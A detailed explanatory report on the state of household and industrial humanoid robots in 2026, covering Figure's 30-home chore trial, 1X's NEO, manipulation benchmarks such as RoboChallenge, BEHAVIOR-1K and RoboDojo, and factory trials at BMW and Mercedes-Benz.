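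Some of these skills carry over to new items and places. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Dyna's improved model folds shirts of various fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour, and its robots have worked in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. Rivière and Denain therefore thought that commercial folding of more varied clothes was within reach.

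The test covers only folding, though. Doing laundry also includes sorting colours, loading the machine, moving wet clothes to the dryer, pairing socks, and knowing whose drawer each thing goes in. A robot that can only fold needs someone to bring it the clean laundry and take the folded clothes away.

### Tidying and bed-making

In February the most complete tidying robot was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which put clothes in laundry baskets, put other things away and made beds, including in homes it hadn't trained in. It often needed more than one try. Galaxea AI's R1 Lite, a $40,000 robot, made beds in a more limited way in a controlled setting and followed instructions with 78% accuracy.

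Figure released two longer demonstrations in the following months. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* explains that the robot has to walk through narrow gaps while carrying things and sometimes free a hand in the middle of a task. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids straighten a bedroom together in two minutes, including handling cloth that both are pulling at once. Neither demonstration showed how the robots would perform in another house. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Figure had trained its earlier models with data from the places where the robots would work.

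### Figure's trial in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure tested its next model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot was Figure 03, a humanoid on legs that is 173 cm tall and weighs 61 kg. It has cameras in its head and palms, and its fingertips can sense a force of three grams.

Figure fixed the scoring rules before the trial. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole chore within a time limit, with no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The evaluation was blind. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels and left them as they fell, or messed up the bed. The counts below come from Figure's own chart, as copied in 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). The 95% intervals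 treat every attempt as independent.

| Chore | Required result | Time limit | Successes | 95% interval | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 32–48% | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded, corners within an inch of each other, and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54–70% | 12 of 140 (9%) |
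| Make the bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 59–74% | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52–61% | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without pretraining, but the counts on its chart work out at 8.3%.

The true intervals are wider than these because attempts in the same home are not independent. A low sofa or a slippery table affects every attempt made there. With an average of 14 attempts per home, if even a tenth of the variation in results came from differences between homes, the overall interval would widen from about 5 percentage points either way to about 7. Chance could easily explain the gap between beds and towels, but almost certainly not the lower score for toys.

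The living room scored lowest because the robot had about 14 chances to fail there, compared with only four when folding towels. If each item were an independent step, the robot would have handled about 94% of the toys correctly and 89% of the towels, so the lower score doesn't mean that toys are harder to handle. By the same measure, Dyna's 99% would give a 96% chance of folding four towels without a failure, though its robots did not have to move around an unfamiliar home.

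Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage. In one clip, a person hands the robot a basket and the robot clears the room in about a minute and a half, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It misses the last object at first, then tries again from another angle. It spends more than five minutes on four towels. At roughly those speeds, 420 attempts would take well over ten hours, so the footage shows only some of them.

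### What "zero-shot" meant

Figure called the trial zero-shot because it had collected no training data in the 30 homes. To keep the toys, towels and bedding new to the robot as well, Figure set them aside before the experiments and used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none appeared in the data it used to teach the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were already in each home.

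Figure had already taught the robot all three chores in other places and fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each. So the trial is good evidence that a robot can do a practised chore in an unfamiliar home. It doesn't show that the robot could do a fourth chore, or that one version of the model could switch between the three.

The model's training data probably also included many videos of people doing similar tasks. Figure pretrained it on Index, a collection of videos that people film of their everyday activities with a phone app or wearable cameras. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. Figure says that none of the tasks in the trial makes up more than 1.90% of Index, but at the current rate, 1.90% of one day's uploads is about 960 hours.

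Pretraining on Index clearly made a large difference. Both models used the same network design and the same examples of each chore, and differed only in whether they had first learned from Index. But the comparison model started from random numbers, whereas Helix 02 started from a vision-language model. The trial therefore doesn't show how much better Index is than a vision-language model, the usual starting point. Figure's closest evidence on that is a comparison with an older Helix 02 model, which it tested in the place where the model had trained. In unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate with half as many examples of the chore.

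Figure also trained four models on different amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Errors in predicting the next movement fell steadily enough as the data increased that Figure could forecast the error of the model trained on the most data from the errors of the other three. Robots usually work better when their models make smaller prediction errors, but the experiment didn't measure how much better a robot would get at making beds.

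### How close this is to a useful robot

At these success rates, a household that asked for all three chores every day would get all three done about one day in six. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) suggests that ten to twelve chores at 80% to 90% would make limited home trials attractive. That seems reasonable, since an owner could then expect the robot to finish most jobs and to do enough different ones to justify having it.

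The rented homes were also easier than most family homes in some ways. Their layouts differed, but they may not have had clutter such as Lego in the carpet or charging cables down the side of the sofa. The robot did not have to decide where things belonged, because all the toys went in one basket. According to Market Business News, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics has not been solved.

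Tidying and laundry stay in the "validated in lab" category because the trial was not a pilot deployment, but the evidence for that rating is now much stronger. In February it consisted largely of demonstrations and a few success rates from the companies. By September it also included 420 attempts in 30 homes, scored by rules Figure had set in advance, although Figure ran the test itself.

### Kitchens

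Rivière and Denain divide kitchen cleaning into three jobs: running the dishwasher, cleaning other items and putting them away, and wiping the surfaces. Robots have done parts of each, but none had done all three by February.

Figure's dishwasher run, made with Helix 02 and released on 27 January 2026, is the longest demonstration. The robot walked to the dishwasher, unloaded it, put the dishes in cabinets, loaded it again and started it. Ngo (2026) reports in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* that the robot performed 61 separate actions in four minutes, or about four seconds each, with no human intervention. That is impressive for a robot that has to balance while carrying crockery, but it was only one successful run, in a kitchen of the kind Figure had trained for.

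Figure's dishwasher demonstrations have also left out forks and knives. Cutlery is thin, shiny and often tangled, so it is much harder to grip than a plate. A robot from the American company Sunday has handled cutlery, reportedly in homes it hadn't trained in, but it took at least four times as long as a person. Physical Intelligence's robots have wiped counters and put utensils in drawers, sometimes in unfamiliar homes.

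A robot may have less trouble with a new kitchen than with a familiar one in an unfamiliar state. Porridge that has dried overnight takes more scrubbing than fresh porridge, and a nearly full dishwasher has fewer places for a plate. Rivière and Denain knew of no tests of such differences. Figure's September trial did not include kitchens, so it is no reason to change their verdict.

### Cooking

Robots can do some cooking at a reasonable speed. Zippy's robot arms cook meat on a hot plate at roughly 60% of human speed for professional chefs, one of whom has two Michelin stars. The arms adjust to the ingredient in the pan, but people peel and cut everything first. Other robots have fried shrimp and made omelettes, and one took two and a half times as long as a person to make a peanut butter sandwich.

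Rivière and Denain set a much harder test. The robot must make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, doing its own chopping and peeling, and must then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A robot that can make spaghetti bolognese, for example, should quickly learn carbonara. By February no general robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe from so few demonstrations.

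Skild AI's S1 attempted pancakes after a single video, but it had human help, and the attempt doesn't show that a robot can be left alone with a hot pan. 1X initially blocks its home robot from doing any cooking, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

### Watering plants and taking out the rubbish

To water a plant, a robot has to find the soil under the leaves and stop pouring before the pot overflows. The Chinese company MindOn trained a Unitree G1 to do it at more than half of human speed, but the robot poured somewhat at random, sometimes onto the leaves, and spilled water on the floor. Skild AI says it taught a robot the task with less than an hour of human demonstrations, but it has released little footage. 1X has also shown its NEO humanoid watering a plant. SMARTmania says NEO does this by itself, but Rivière and Denain thought the demonstration they saw did not look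 autonomous. None of the three companies had shown its robot with unfamiliar plants.

Different robots have done different parts of taking out the rubbish. Tesla's Optimus picked up a bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, but it didn't have to walk anywhere. Loki Robotics' wheeled robot carried a bag out of a building, but it has only one arm and can't close a bag. Loki says its robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with people taking remote control in many unusual situations.

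In February, the missing steps were closing the bag and getting it out of the indoor bin. Apptronik's Apollo 2 has since tied bin bags in a laboratory, though it failed more often than it succeeded. A full bag can also catch on the rim and tear as the robot pulls it out, spilling rubbish that the robot probably can't clean up.

### What people can buy

NEO, made by 1X, is the best-known humanoid meant for housework. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X began taking pre-orders in late October 2025, at $20,000 for early access or $499 a month for a subscription that starts later. The company promised the first American deliveries in 2026 and deliveries to other countries from 2027.

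In November 2026, SMARTmania reported that 1X's Californian factory was already making robots, but described deliveries to the first owners as still to come. There is therefore little sign that NEO had reached many paying customers by early December, and pre-orders are not evidence that it works in their homes. According to Particle News' *1x opens preorders for neo home robot with remote operators*, the company initially excludes households with young children and limits the robot's load to 55 pounds (25 kg).

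The Robot Report says 1X's NEO is supposed to be able to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. Software updates are meant to add to the chores it can do alone. For unfamiliar chores, owners can book remote help from 1X employees, called Experts, who wear virtual-reality headsets. These sessions also produce training data.

In an early press test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it almost fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was controlling it throughout. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot saw it do nothing autonomously, Particle News reports. The robot may have improved in the year since, but the test shows that better AI alone would not make it quick, because its body and controls limited it even with a person operating it.

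Remote help is also expensive. If an Expert costs 1X $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours of help, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot itself. At two minutes per item, that is enough time to fold 25 pieces of clothing a day. So the subscription makes commercial sense only if NEO soon does most of its work alone, or if 1X is willing to lose money in exchange for data.

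### A stranger's view of the home

An Expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about adult eye level. 1X allows Experts, who work in the United States, to connect only at a time the owner has booked, and only after the owner lets them in by voice or through the app. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while someone else is in control. The software blurs people, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter.

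Each protection has a drawback. Blurring faces doesn't hide letters on the table, and a robot that isn't allowed into the bathroom can't clean it. Owners can keep 1X's staff from guiding the robot by guiding it themselves with their own headset, from anywhere in the world, but they then spend their own time on the chore.

1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, calls the arrangement a social contract, in which people who buy NEO in 2026 supply data from their homes and the company uses it to improve the robot. Sharing is voluntary, and 1X says the robot also works without it. But owners would least like to share the messy, private situations that robots have encountered least often.

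Other companies collect data from homes before they sell a robot. Sunday has placed data-recording gloves in more than 500 households and planned to begin home tests of its robot in late 2026, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*. Figure's partnership with the property company Brookfield gives it access to video from 100,000 homes. Rivière and Denain put the price of the Figure 03 robot at $130,000, so most families can't realistically buy one yet.

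Much cheaper humanoids are reaching buyers in China. PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots in seven cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and had made 10,000 by 8 November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Chinese companies are developing such robots as companions, assistants and service platforms. PrimeBOT's output is good evidence that a factory can make personal robots quickly and cheaply, but not that the robots can do household chores such as folding towels.

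## What manipulation benchmarks measure and how robots score

For its 30-home trial, Figure chose the chores, wrote the rules and tested only its own models, so the results don't show how its robots compare with anyone else's. A benchmark allows comparison by giving every developer the same tasks and rules, but a model's score also depends on what those tasks and rules are. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, for example, has scored 98% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

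### How a benchmark works

A benchmark's organisers choose the tasks and usually supply demonstrations for training. Before each attempt, a person or a program sets out the objects. The model then controls the robot until it finishes, fails or runs out of time, and the organisers score the attempt.

In simulation, a program can reset the scene exactly and run many copies at once. RoboChallenge, RoboArena and ManipulationNet use real robots, so a person has to put everything back, and small differences in how they do this can change the result. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which lets developers control real robots over the internet, compared three kinds of tester. People who had recorded the demonstrations tried to set out the objects as they had in training. Newcomers who had only read the instructions got less stable results. The models' own developers got the best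 results, because they noticed which positions suited the model and kept using them.

Testers at RoboChallenge now see a photograph of the starting scene laid over the live camera image and move the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues found this more consistent than relying on experienced testers.

RoboChallenge also gives partial credit by splitting each task into stages worth ten points in total. In the drawer-opening task, a robot gets two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning its gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for moving its arm back. It loses half a point for each retry. A robot that always completes the first two stages without retrying but never opens the drawer would score 50 out of 100 with a success rate of zero.

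### Why one model scores anywhere from 7% to 98%

The table shows success rates for π0.5 on several benchmarks. They come from Yakefu and colleagues, from the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which describes a rival VLA from Alibaba's Qwen team, and from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated and real tasks.

| Benchmark | Robots | Success rate of π0.5 |
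|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, test scenes similar to training | Simulated | 97.6% |
| RoboTwin, plain scenes as in training | Simulated | 73.1% |
| RoboTwin, with clutter and new backgrounds, lighting and table heights | Simulated | 47.9% |
| RoboChallenge, a separate version for each task | Real | 42.7% |
| RoboChallenge, one version for each type of robot | Real | 17.7% |
| RoboCasa365, kitchen tasks | Simulated | 16.9% |
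| RoboDojo, real tasks | Real | 12.8% |
| RoboDojo, simulated tasks | Simulated | 6.9% |

Task difficulty and how closely the test resembles the training matter more than whether the robot is real or simulated, so tests on real robots are not always harder. The two RoboTwin scores isolate the effect of resemblance to the training, because the model had the same training both times. When the scenes changed, π0.5 lost about a third of its successes. StarVLA, which had no large-scale training on robot data, fell from 58.1% to 10.6%, while the best version of Qwen-RobotManip fell only from 84.7% to 69.4%.

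A benchmark stops being informative when most models score close to 100%. On LIBERO, Qwen-RobotManip scored 99.1% with pretraining on robot data and 98.2% without it, which makes pretraining look almost useless. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position, it scored 89.0% with pretraining and 78.3% without it.

The number of tasks one model has to do also affects its score. On RoboChallenge, π0.5 succeeded 42.7% of the time when developers trained a separate version for each task, but 17.7% when one version had to do all the tasks for a given type of robot. The number of tasks accounts for only part of that drop. The shared versions learned from about 50 demonstrations per task, compared with as many as 1,000 for the separate versions, and different people trained the two sets.

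Who runs the test can matter as much as any of these choices. *RoboSeed* (2026) compares developers' official results with results from other researchers who ran the same models. In the official results, LingBot lifted a pot in 100 of 100 attempts and handed over a block in 95, but it managed only 16 and 5 when other researchers ran it. OpenWAM came within a few points of its official scores on both tasks. A setup mistake could explain LingBot's poor results, so they don't prove that the official scores were inflated, but someone who downloads a model may also get lower scores than the official ones.

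### 89% on a tabletop and 12% in a house

RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K both test simulated robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, contrasts a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench with 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K. Its summary presents this as a gap between simulation and the real world, with robots succeeding in only 12% of "real household tasks", although the chapter itself and the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation* both describe BEHAVIOR-1K as a simulation. Its activities are real only in that the organisers asked people which chores they wanted robots to do.

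RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K differ mainly in their tasks. The RLBench score covers 18 short tasks, such as picking up an object, stacking items or operating a simple mechanism, with 100 demonstrations of each. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated robot moves around a house and works for several minutes. It may have to search several rooms, open containers, and cook or slice food.

Task length alone could produce a gap this large. If a robot got each step right 89.4% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would complete a 19-step job in 12% of attempts. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that length explains the whole gap.

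### BEHAVIOR's results more than tripled in a year

The 12.4% comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which used 50 of the 1,000 activities. The winner, Robot Learning Collective, wrote in *winning behavior 1k challenge* that its model had almost solved some tasks but failed all ten trials of others.

For 2026 the organisers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and supplied 20,000 demonstrations totalling 1,950 hours, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026). That works out at nearly six minutes per demonstration. They announced the results in November. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry, gives these scores from the organisers' private test:

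| Entry | Partial credit | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner (50 tasks) | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 second place (100 tasks) | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 third place | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026 fourth place | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 2026 fifth place | 0.495 | 30.9% |

Partial credit decides the ranking, so the winner must have scored at least 0.615 on that measure. Robots also got further in failed attempts than before. After subtracting the full credit earned for completed tasks, the second-placed entry averaged 0.35 on the attempts it failed, compared with 0.16 for the 2025 winner.

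The new tasks don't explain the rise. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that the fourth-placed system completed 41.4% of attempts on the original 50 tasks. That test used public starting positions, which developers can practise on, whereas the 12.4% score came from hidden ones. But Robot Learning Collective found little difference between public and hidden scores in 2025, so most of the improvement is probably real.

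Not every team improved that much. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the ninth-placed entry, from a team that appears to be the 2025 winner. The team's partial credit on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, although it now used one trained version of its policy for every task instead of four. The policy still had trouble with objects in unfamiliar positions. In seven of ten public trials of cooking bacon, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in any of the 199 demonstrations.

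The challenge also shows how easily a team could inflate its score. If the second-placed team had run each test several times and kept the best attempt, its success rate would have been 79.5%. Three tries per test would be enough to reach that rate if each try had a 41.2% chance of success. The organisers ban this and allow only one attempt per starting position.

They are much less strict about thinking time. The model can take up to ten minutes over a single response, within an overall time limit. The simulated house is paused while the model thinks, whereas in a real house a frying pan would keep heating.

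### RoboDojo

RoboDojo, published in July 2026, has 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms and 18 real-world tasks. Its organisers trained 30 models on the simulated tasks themselves, with 100 demonstrations of most tasks, and usually tested each model 150 times per task. Three expert teleoperators attempted the same tasks using virtual-reality equipment.

| Ability tested in simulation | Tasks | Best model | Human operators |
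|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 12 | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 8 | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 8 | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Average of the best overall model | 42 | 8.8% | 76.0% |

The lowest score is the most relevant to general-purpose robots. The tasks absent from the training data had new goals but required skills that the data included, such as grasping. Almost no model could apply those skills to the new goals.

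The real tasks included plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. The tests used three types of two-armed robot, with ten attempts per task. Three people scored each attempt without knowing which model controlled the robot. π0.5 did best of the ten models, with a 12.8% success rate. Almost half of its 23 successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright.

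Human operators controlling the same real robots succeeded every time. Each operator had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, but their success shows that the arms, grippers and cameras were good enough for the tasks and that the failures came from the models.

The models often did part of a job without finishing it. With partial credit, π0.5 scored 22.9 out of 100 on the real tasks, nearly twice its success rate. Chen and colleagues blame poor alignment, trouble handling contact and failure to recover from mistakes. In a simulated task with a key, many models failed to line the key up and then tried to insert it anyway.

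Some models also moved jerkily. In a simulator, a sudden jolt may only lower the score, but a real arm can damage itself or hit something. One model, DM0, completed none of the real tasks and moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely and sometimes step in for safety.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

RoboDojo tested ten models both in simulation and on real robots, and the two rankings agreed only partly. InternVLA-A1 came second on the real tasks but eighth in simulation, while StarVLA-α came eighth on the real tasks but fourth in simulation. When the models are ranked by partial credit, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, though this is a rough estimate with only ten models. The real tasks were also not copies of the simulated ones, so the mismatch isn't purely a failure of simulation.

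Nvidia reports a closer match for RoboLab, its simulated benchmark. RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, which rates models on real robots using a system like the one for chess players. A simulation can therefore be a good guide to which model is better without predicting its success rate on a real robot. (In October 2026 a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, beat every listed robot model on RoboLab by 57.1% to 42.9% or less, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026).)

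### Progress on RoboChallenge's real robots

RoboChallenge has the clearest record of progress on physical robots. Its 30 tasks all take place on or around a table, and each model gets ten attempts at each. They include folding a dishcloth, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable. These are the results for developers who used one version of their model for all the tasks on each type of robot:

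| Model | Date | Success rate | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2025 | 9% | 20 |
| π0.5 | 2025 | 18% | 31 |
| DM0 | February 2026 | 37% | 48 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | June 2026 | 45% | 60 |

The February date comes from Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*. As of early December, no published score appears to have surpassed Qwen-RobotManip's. Each model made 300 attempts, so Qwen-RobotManip's lead over DM0 is probably too large to be luck.

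Qwen-RobotManip's 45% average combines very different results on individual tasks. It succeeded in all ten attempts at four tasks, including stacking bowls and turning on a tap, and failed all ten at eight others. When wiping a table, it earned 72.5 points out of 100 for partial progress but never finished the job. It also failed every attempt to open a drawer, while DM0 succeeded in nine of ten.

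DM0 scored 37% on RoboChallenge but 0% on RoboDojo's real tasks. The tasks, robots and training data differed. RoboDojo's organisers also trained DM0 themselves, whereas RoboChallenge leaves training to whoever submits the model. Neither score is a general measure of DM0's ability.

RoboChallenge also relies on developers' honesty. Because the models run on the developers' own computers, the organisers can't confirm which model is controlling the robot, or rule out that a person is. RoboDojo has stricter rules for verified entries, which must pass a check on hidden layouts and include the trained model and code so that others can repeat the test.

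### What the scores leave out

Benchmark trials are short. In RoboDojo, 180 real attempts with π0.5 took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds each, including scene resets. A motor that overheats after two hours of steady work, or a cable that wears out after a month, would have little effect on such a test.

The scores also leave out human labour. Someone resets the objects after every attempt and stands ready to stop the robot, whereas a robot at home has to start with objects wherever its last attempt left them. The rankings don't account for how much computing power a system needs either. The second-placed BEHAVIOR system needs about 56 GB of graphics memory, more than consumer graphics cards have.

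Few benchmarks measure damage or danger directly. One exception in the AI Index is ResponsibleRobotBench, which has 23 tasks involving electrical, fire, chemical and human-related hazards. A task counts as successful only if the robot also meets the safety conditions, which an ordinary success rate does not measure. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.64, so it failed more than a third of the time.

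RoboDojo also leaves out many of the strongest robot models. Its 30 models don't include π0.7, Gemini Robotics 2 or Figure's Helix models, and π0.5, the leader on its real tasks, dates from 2025. The benchmark's low scores are good evidence of how well models that outsiders can train perform with 100 demonstrations per task, but they probably understate what the leading companies' robots could do in late 2026.

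Even so, benchmarks are the only like-for-like record of progress. Company trials change the robot, the tasks and the rules along with the model, so any of these could explain a rise in success from one announcement to the next. A benchmark keeps most of them fixed, and its results can be fairly repeatable. When Chen and colleagues ran their real-world tests three times with each of three models, the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, although results for single tasks varied much more. Benchmarks also reveal weaknesses that companies have little reason to publicise, such as the drop in success when the lighting and clutter change.

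### How fast are scores rising?

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench | About 48% (2022) | 89.4% (2025) | 80% in three years |
| BEHAVIOR | 12.4% (2025) | 41.2% for second place (2026) | 33% in a year |
| RoboChallenge, one version per robot type | 17.7% (2025) | 45% (June 2026) | 33% in less than a year |

These improvements are large and appear in both simulated and real tests, but projecting them forward is risky. BEHAVIOR's best known success rate rose by about 29 percentage points in a year, and two annual results can't show whether it will keep rising at that pace. If it did, it would pass 90% in less than two years. If failures instead kept falling by a third each year, reaching 90% would take more than four years.

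Scores can also jump for reasons other than steady progress in robotics. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports 57.4% on RoboCasa365 in July 2026, compared with 35.9% for Qwen-RobotManip a month earlier. The higher score came from a different company's model, trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, so the gap doesn't mean robots improved that much at kitchen work in a month. The same model beat the next best on RoboDojo's simulated tasks by about five percentage points, so it would score roughly 14% if the runner-up was the leader from early July.

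Developers also train on demonstrations of the test tasks, so part of any rise in scores reflects better preparation for those tasks. The improvement on RoboChallenge is the most useful evidence of progress toward general-purpose robots, because it comes from physical machines and each model had to do several jobs. But every developer could train on its 30 tasks in advance. The best model on RoboDojo succeeded less than 2% of the time on tasks missing from the training data.

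## Robots at work in factories and warehouses

Factories can largely avoid the unfamiliar tasks that nearly every model failed on RoboDojo, because engineers can give each robot one job and arrange the surroundings to suit it. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). That brought the total in operation to five million, and nearly all of them follow fixed programs. Humanoids that run on learned models have started to work near them, but only in trials and a few paid contracts. They mostly move familiar objects from one place to another.

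### How many humanoids there are, and who buys them

Unitree has published the most detailed sales figures, because it had to file a prospectus before listing its shares in Shanghai. It sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Annual sales rose from five in 2023 to 5,215 in 2025, according to The Robot Report. Unitree separately announced more than 5,500 deliveries in 2025, not counting wheeled models, according to Shen's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. American companies shipped far fewer. The research firm Omdia put Tesla, Figure and Agility at 150 each, according to the South China Morning Post.

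The number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 is less certain. Business Case Weekly's *BCW 35* puts Unitree's market share at 32.4%. If that share refers to 5,500 robots, companies shipped about 17,000 in total. If it is based on Omdia's earlier estimate of 4,200 Unitree shipments, the total was closer to 13,000. Either total is 2% to 3% of the number of industrial robots installed that year.

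The 2026 total will probably be higher. PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of cheap personal robots, had produced 10,000 by early November. If it delivers them all this year and every other company matches its 2025 shipments, the total will pass 20,000. But PrimeBOT's robots are companions and assistants, so they would add almost nothing to the number working in factories.

Most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research. About 70% of Unitree's humanoids went to universities and research institutions, according to The Robot Report. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that research and education brought in 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue. The Standard's *What is Unitree* also mentions government-backed projects that use the robots for teaching and demonstrations. Gavin Kenneally, who runs the rival company Ghost Robotics, told The Robot Report that fewer than 10% of Unitree's sales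 were for commercial deployments. If a tenth of all humanoids shipped in 2025 went to paid work, that would be 1,300 to 1,700 robots, or roughly one for every 400 new industrial robots. This estimate is rough because it relies on a competitor's figure and other companies may have a different mix of customers.

Some humanoids in factories are there partly to collect training data. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots collect it at customers' sites, including those of Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO, through both teleoperation and autonomous work, according to Verdict's *Apptronik opens robot training hub in Austin, Texas and debuts Apollo 2*. The number of robots on site therefore overstates how many are doing a job by themselves.

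Companies buy far more robots that mainly drive than humanoid robots. IFR counts almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, a category it keeps separate from industrial robots. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, seven to nine times the number of humanoids.

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

The most complete public record of a humanoid at work comes from the BMW trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, a legged humanoid, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three at a time on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. It had to place the parts to within 5 mm in about two seconds, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*.

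The robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. At three parts per load, that is about 30,000 loads, which matches the 30,000 cars that Figure says it helped to build. The robot averaged one load every 150 seconds, while the job allowed 84 seconds. These totals don't show whether it could keep up with the 84-second cycle all day, because it may have spent time waiting for the rest of the line, and the hours may include pauses.

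Figure also aimed for the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no interventions during a shift. It hasn't published results for either target. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift contains 240 loads, so a robot that was right 99% of the time would still get two or three wrong. To meet both targets, it would have to correct those loads itself.

The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, over a project of ten or eleven months. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the robot only practised outside production hours until some time in March 2025. It then moved to live production, still as a single robot doing the same limited task. A month before that move, Figure's chief executive had described a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. Two robots had taken part by the end of the project, according to Assembly Magazine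 (2025).

BMW also had to put up barriers and improve the 5G coverage in the hall so that the robot would stay connected, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives*. The body shop was an easy place to start. BMW Group says it chose the area because it was already highly automated. Mobile robots deliver almost all the material there, and the staff are used to new machines.

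Within those limits the trial went well, and BMW says the move from the laboratory to the production line was faster than it expected. Over the 1,250 hours, the robot's forearm, which packs motors, cables and electronics into a small space, broke down more often than any other part, a problem that a short demonstration might have missed. Figure therefore redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

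That model, Figure 03, arrived at the same plant in 2026 for a harder job called sequencing. The robot has to take unsorted parts from large containers and put them into the slots of a trolley in the order workers will need them. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, describes this as a frequent task in car factories. The robot also pulls the heavy trolley, so it has to keep its balance while stepping and handling a load. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* gives no speed, success rate or number of interventions, so for now it is evidence only that the robot can attempt the job.

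BMW is also trying AEON, a humanoid on wheels from the Swiss-based company Hexagon Robotics, in Leipzig. The robot had its first test there in December 2025, and BMW planned a pilot from summer 2026 in battery assembly and component production. Using the same robot for several kinds of work would be a better test of general-purpose ability than another year of loading sheet metal.

### What 96% means at Mercedes-Benz

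Mercedes-Benz gave Apollo 2 the same job, sorting parts for individual cars. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and laid them on trays in the order each vehicle needed. It worked on running production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the robot's AI model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, lost very little performance in the move to the factory.

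Google DeepMind announced the result on 10 November 2026, but it is unclear from the published accounts what counted as one attempt. It could have been a single bracket or a full tray. To see how much this matters, suppose the robot places one bracket every 30 seconds in an eight-hour shift, a tray holds ten, and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. None of these numbers comes from the trial.

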